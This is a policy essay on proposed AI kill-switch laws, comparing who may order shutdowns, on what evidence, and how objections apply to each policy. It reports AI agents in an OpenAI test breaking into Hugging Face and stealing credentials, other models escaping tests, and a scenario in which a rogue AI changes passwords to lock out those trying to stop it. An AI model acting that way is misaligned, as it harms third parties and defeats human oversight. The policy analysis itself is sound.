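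It is less clear whether the bill covers a model that its developer uses only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on an OpenAI research model that wasn't for sale. The bill wouldn't cover a developer that sold nothing, however powerful its models were. OpenAI would presumably be covered because it sells other models, and since the definition of covered technology doesn't require a system to be on the market, OpenAI might need a kill switch for its research model too. But the definition of a covered company repeatedly refers to "such technology", meaning the technology that the company sells, so a lawyer could argue that the duties apply only to that technology. The drafters could settle the question by adding a sentence that says whether the duties extend to models that aren't sold.

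The bill may not cover an incident that begins in a test. It excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing", so that researchers can provoke bad behaviour without triggering an emergency. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a structured test at the time. The government could argue that the break-in happened on another company's computers, so it was no longer testing in a controlled environment, which is how the bill defines red-teaming. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a dispute over those words could delay the response to an attack.

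The drafters almost certainly did not have this case in mind, because the draft is dated 13 July, the day Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents and three days before it disclosed the attack. They could close the gap by exempting only events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

### Who else could decide

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have left the decision mainly to developers. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to halt training and stop every copy and derivative under their control, and to have a written protocol describing when they would do so. The state's attorney general could have sued, but no official could have ordered a shutdown on their own authority. The bill didn't require developers to stop copies that other people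 had downloaded, which would have been impossible, and it provided no other way to stop them. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026, the Commission can also fine developers that disobey up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must state its grounds for an order and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before issuing it. In an urgent case it can act at once, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. Its authority extends only to the European market, so a model it recalled could keep running elsewhere.

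| | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | What appeal | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Secretary of Commerce | A risk that the models reach foreign military intelligence; no details in the letter | Hours | Apply for a licence, or sue | When Commerce chooses |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A finding that a listed incident has occurred | No fixed time | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Not stated |
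| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Conditions in its own safety protocol | "Promptly" | Not needed | When the developer chooses |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Stated grounds, such as a serious concern after an evaluation | Usually after at least 10 working days; at once if urgent | EU courts | No fixed date |

The AI Kill Switch Act has no clause on how an order ends. The Secretary could withdraw it after a petition, or a court could strike it down, but the order doesn't expire, and the bill doesn't specify what a company must show before it can restart. It also leaves open whether a company that repairs the fault on the tenth day, after the 48 hours have passed, can petition again.

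California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* describes a shutdown power that would use the least restrictive measure that works and take effect immediately, with court review, a way to rescind the order and an investigation afterwards. Using the least restrictive measure might have changed a good deal in June. Officials could have asked Anthropic to block the one technique, or to divert all security questions to a weaker model, and left the rest of Fable 5 running while they investigated.

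Shutdown orders should both take effect immediately and be open to rescission. Suppose, for illustration, that a model would do 100 units of harm a day if it were dangerous, and that shutting it down would do its users 5 units of harm a day. A shutdown is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5 per cent. If an alarming report puts the chance at 20 per cent, an immediate shutdown is justified, even though the alarm is probably false. If a week of testing then lowers the chance to 2 per cent, the order should be rescinded, because each further day of shutdown would do users 5 units of harm to prevent an expected 2.

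Officials can therefore order a shutdown on limited evidence, as long as they are required to review the decision later. If the June order had expired after seven days unless renewed with written findings, Commerce would have had to produce those findings by 19 June or let Fable 5 return.

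## Should developers be required to build kill switches?

The House's AI Kill Switch Act would make large developers keep the ability to stop their models and would let an official order them to use it. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a switch but leave it mainly in the developers' hands, according to Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Someone could reasonably support one bill and oppose the other, because the debate runs together four policies:

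- a duty to have a switch;
- a duty to test it;
- a government power to order its use;
- a duty to provide emergency access, by opening a use-lock or restoring a stopped system for people who urgently need it.

California's expert panel recommended everything on this list except emergency access. Large developers would have to show that they can shut a model down (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The state could order a shutdown if a system posed an imminent danger and its developer couldn't or wouldn't contain it (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

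In early December 2026, these were all still proposals. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that in California, Newsom was planning an executive order to prepare state agencies for the new laws, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised "real shutdown authority".

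### The argument for a mandate

Supporters seldom set out their case step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Some AI incidents could cause grave harm faster than ordinary law can respond.
2. A tested ability to stop the system would reduce that harm.
3. Developers won't maintain this ability well enough unless someone makes them.
4. A government can keep the dangers of a mandate smaller than its benefits.

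If all four are true, there is a good case for making developers build and test a kill switch. The case for letting officials order its use also requires that developers with working switches sometimes fail to use them when they should, and that officials find out in time to do better.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports only part of that. OpenAI's staff did let a run continue after an alert in June. But during the attack, nobody in government could have ordered OpenAI to stop its agents, because nobody yet knew the agents were OpenAI's.

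### Speed and severity

Lieu argues that kill switches have become necessary because AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions. Reporting rules were not written for actions that take hours. According to a California Assembly analysis, the state's existing rules give a developer 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Under the 15-day deadline, a report on a three-day attack could arrive more than a week after the attack ended. The panel wants to shorten that deadline to 48 hours, which would help investigators, but most of a three-day attack could still pass before the report was due.

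The evidence that such incidents would be grave is weaker. California law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single event could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and the agents are known to have taken only credentials and four private code repositories. The California governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their tests, but many minor incidents don't show how bad the worst one would be. An opinion article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), calls the summer's break-ins "warning shots", which seems about right.

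Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the July agents had gone rogue. He told Reason, for its article *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, that by most accounts the system did what it was directed to do and found security flaws along the way. But OpenAI had told its agents to hack test software, not another company. A victim also needs the attack to stop whether the agent is disobeying its instructions or taking them too far.

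A better objection is that the law can already move quickly. In June, Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 less than five hours after the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Rozenshtein's complaint, as Small Wars Journal summarises it, is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for using it. So for models on public sale, the law may be fast enough but lack standards. But the July attack began in a test inside OpenAI, and export controls would have been a strange tool for stopping that test.

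This premise would be much stronger if an incident did serious physical or financial damage within hours, before anyone outside the company knew about it. It would be weaker if agents were in wide use for several years and their victims managed to contain the attacks themselves. Supporters don't want to wait for stronger evidence, and another California Assembly analysis includes a warning that, if AI abilities leap suddenly, waiting could make it too late to reduce the harm.

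### Whether the switch would reach the danger

ControlAI compares its proposed kill switch with the stop buttons on factory equipment. It suggests a drill every six months in which all advanced AI services shut down for five minutes, with penalties for companies that don't comply. It models these drills on the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test with a message every hour.

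Ten minutes of lost service a year is a minor disruption, but shutting down every service at once would leave customers with no rival to turn to, and a service that didn't restart cleanly could be gone for hours. Developers could take turns, although this wouldn't test whether they can all stop together. A drill on a known date also tests only the technical step, which took up little of the delay in July. Developers would learn more by planting a misbehaving agent without warning their staff and measuring how long the staff take to notice and stop it.

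The most common objection to requiring kill switches is that the switch won't reach the dangerous copy of an AI system. Andrellos Mitchell, a lawyer quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, says a switch depends on a central point of control that AI doesn't have.

This objection is decisive against any promise that a switch will stop every copy of every model, but it is weaker against a modest mandate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own models, and the most capable models are usually hosted. Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who doubts that any global shutdown would be reliable, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping AI in a single building could be "trivially easy".

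Suppose hosted models cause three quarters of the damage from AI incidents, and a tested switch would halve that damage. The switch would then prevent 37.5 per cent of all damage, even if it couldn't stop any downloaded copies. These numbers are invented, and the share prevented might be much smaller if a system that spreads by itself could do far more harm than everything else combined, because most of the expected damage could then come from a system the switch can't reach.

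Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which a kill switch could fail for a different reason. A rogue AI is attacking air traffic control and the power grid, and it has changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. A switch that depends on those passwords would be useless. A good test could expose this weakness in advance by giving human attackers the access an agent might obtain and asking them to keep the system running. This is a reason to require a test, since a company could otherwise satisfy the law with a switch that fails in the emergency it is meant for.

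This premise would be hard to dispute if several developers ran unannounced drills and stopped every copy of their models within minutes, including forgotten ones. It would be much less convincing if the next serious attack came from a model someone had downloaded.

### Whether developers would do it anyway

Developers benefit from being able to stop their models, but they may not benefit enough to pay for a good kill switch. Suppose a switch costs $50 million a year to maintain and prevents $200 million of expected damage, of which the developer would suffer only $30 million. Society as a whole gains $150 million, but the developer loses $20 million. Competition adds to the problem. Mike Litvinenko, a technology executive, told TechRound that companies shouldn't be the only ones able to pause a model, because the market rewards them for releasing new abilities first.

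In July, OpenAI restarted its tests too early and was slow to find every version of the research model, which fits this premise fairly well. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability*, an essay on the industry's incentives, that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens if Congress doesn't act.

One argument against requiring kill switches is that OpenAI built Control Room, and MuleSoft sells the agent kill switch that Axios describes, without a kill-switch law making them do so. Customers are also asking for such switches. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that some companies write them into contracts with AI vendors so that they can stop a system they can't otherwise control.

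These examples show that developers will build switches, but not that they will build them soon enough or for everyone's benefit. OpenAI extended Control Room after its agents had attacked another company and while Congress was considering a mandate. A contract protects the customer who signs it, but it wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, which wasn't a customer when agents from someone else's test broke in.

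Making developers pay for the damage seems a useful addition to a mandate but a poor substitute for one in the worst cases. A developer that expected to pay the full $200 million would maintain the $50 million switch without being told to. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* recommends clear liability rules, along with compulsory attack testing and stronger security requirements. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is already suing OpenAI over its agents' attacks. But a court can't collect more than a company owns, and Hugging Face couldn't at first tell whose model had attacked it.

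Thierer worries that a mandate would make developers less careful. He expects companies to do only what the law requires, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety", when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. Whether he is right depends on how strict the minimum is. Suppose five developers can stop all their agents in 5, 10, 30, 120 and 600 minutes, an average of 153. If the law allows 60 minutes and they all take exactly that long, the average falls to 60. If it allows 300 minutes, the average rises to 300.

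Lawmakers may well set a limit that developers can easily meet. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state AI laws that passed tended to mirror what the industry was already doing, while the stricter bills failed. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing each developer's test results, so that companies would still benefit from doing better than the limit requires.

The test would need an honest auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. The panel therefore suggests that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

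A mandate would add little if independent tests found that most developers already had fast, reliable switches. If the tests instead found forgotten copies of models and stop procedures that nobody had tried, the need for a mandate would be one of the easier premises to defend.

### One target for attackers

In a Washington Examiner essay, a group of lawyers and technologists argues that a mandatory switch would create new dangers for the infrastructure the economy depends on. They prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. CyberScoop calls the switch a back door and compares it with the Clipper chip, but concedes that Clipper exposed private messages, whereas a kill switch would let someone force a service offline.

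That difference weakens the comparison. A developer that hosts a model can already turn it off, and so can an intruder who takes over the right accounts. The mandate gives intruders a new way in only if it requires a new connection, such as a button in a government office or a standard mechanism that every developer must install. The House bill doesn't require such a button, because an official would order the company to act and the company's own staff could carry out the order.

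Critics have a stronger argument about speed, because an intruder could use a fast switch as quickly as the developer could. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that losing access to a model could disrupt businesses' workflows overnight, and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller firms would suffer most because they are likely to depend on the same few models. The developer can limit this danger by letting one person stop a single session but requiring several people to agree before stopping a whole service.

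The alternatives critics propose are mostly compatible with a kill switch. For example, better security makes a break-in less likely, and a switch limits the harm if one happens anyway.

### Use against a disfavoured firm

Thierer calls a mandated switch over any information system "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Reason notes that similar fears helped defeat a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch. The worry is plausible, since a federal court found in August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism.

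A duty merely to have a switch adds little to this danger, since Anthropic closed two models in an evening without one. The power to order a shutdown adds a good deal, unless the law limits it. Ryoji Morii, a consultancy founder, told TechRound that someone will abuse the power if too few people hold it, but that it will be useless in an emergency if too many do. Litvinenko would give the power to a public body with technical expertise, a clear standard of evidence and supervision by the courts.

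Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, think lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who decides, what the switch turns off, and what justifies using it. California's panel has the fullest answer so far. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could act on an imminent threat of catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control, but only with the least restrictive measure that would work, and the developer could ask a court to suspend the order.

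The grounds for stopping a model are the weakest part of these proposals. An outline of a federal SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress released in November, would allow officials to stop a model that posed a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a company blog post, objects that phrases like this are matters of judgement and don't establish what evidence is enough. Some judgement is unavoidable, because nobody can list every dangerous thing a future model might do. But a law could require officials to record their evidence when they issue an order, which would make it harder to invent a reason later.

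The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control of their software, accepts the idea of a kill switch. But its campaigns manager, Greg Farough, objects to AI companies controlling the switch and doesn't trust an independent organisation even to check that it works, according to FOSS Force's *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (2026). The columnist Christine Hall takes him to mean that only the person using the software should be able to turn it off. That rule is reasonable for a program on someone's own laptop but bad for an agent attacking a third party, since the user may be the attacker or may not know what the agent is doing.

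### Silence and departure

A company may look less hard for problems with its models if finding them could lead to a shutdown. After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic searched its own records and reported three break-ins by its models. It might have been less forthcoming if reporting them could have shut down its business.

Suppose reporting a problem carries a 20 per cent chance of a shutdown that costs $100 million, which is an expected cost of $20 million. If outsiders have only a 5 per cent chance of discovering a problem the company hides, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $400 million before reporting costs less than hiding. If auditors raise that chance to 50 per cent, a penalty of just over $40 million is enough. California's panel would give auditors enough access to the models to make discovery more likely, and would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and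 former employees. Its shutdown power also applies only when a developer can't or won't contain the danger, so a company that reports a problem and fixes it is less likely to be shut down.

The FRONTIER Act, an updated federal bill, would add civil penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI. Fining companies for failing to report near misses encourages disclosure, but if they are fined for the near misses themselves, they have a reason to keep quiet.

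Users might also respond to a mandate by moving to open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. The June order, which Mondaq describes as cutting off the United Kingdom without warning, gave them a reason to do so. Thierer adds that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, and he compares the likely result with commercial drones, where years of American approvals and paperwork let China take over the market. The comparison fits poorly with a duty to have a switch, because that duty doesn't require anyone to approve a model before its release. It fits better if foreign customers come to expect arbitrary shutdowns.

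Customers who leave hosted models could eventually help open-weight models catch up, which would put a growing share of the most capable systems out of reach of any kill switch. The departing customers aren't dangerous in themselves, and criminals already have reasons to prefer a model without monitoring.

A few years of rare, narrow shutdown orders that courts upheld would strongly support the premise that a government can control the dangers of a mandate. The premise would be much weaker if an intruder used a mandated switch to take down a major service, a court found that an order was retaliation, or companies largely stopped making voluntary reports after the law passed.

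### Which objections apply to which policy

| Objection | Duty to have a switch | Duty to test it | Power to order its use | Duty to provide emergency access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It won't reach downloaded copies | Strong | Strong | Strong | Doesn't apply |
| Attackers gain a target | Weak if the developer already controls the servers | Weak, though a drill can go wrong | Strong if officials hold a button; weak if they send an order | Strong if anyone holds a master key |
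| Firms stop at the legal minimum | Strong | Weaker if results are public | Weak | Moderate: firms may answer only as fast as they must |
| A government targets a disfavoured firm | Weak | Moderate, through selective inspections | Strong | Strong, if it can compel service |
| Firms disclose fewer problems | Weak | Moderate, if failed tests bring fines | Strong | Weak |
| Users move to open-weight models | Weak | Weak | Strong | Reversed: reliable access gives them a reason to stay |

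Emergency access needs a separate argument, because it is meant to prevent the harm that locks and shutdowns cause. After the July attack, Clem Delangue called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", though he didn't ask for a law requiring it. Under such a law, a developer would face a fine for refusing a genuine defender but none for helping an impostor, so it would open the lock too readily. Governments could also abuse the law. In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services.

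A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. The law could require developers to vet hospitals, utilities and other likely applicants in advance and to answer their emergency requests within, say, an hour, but let the developer decide whether to grant each request.

That still wouldn't help a hospital if the government had ordered the developer to stop the model the hospital uses, because the developer couldn't lawfully grant an exception. When signing such an order, the official would have to either decide whether any users may keep a restricted service or name someone who can grant exceptions at any hour.
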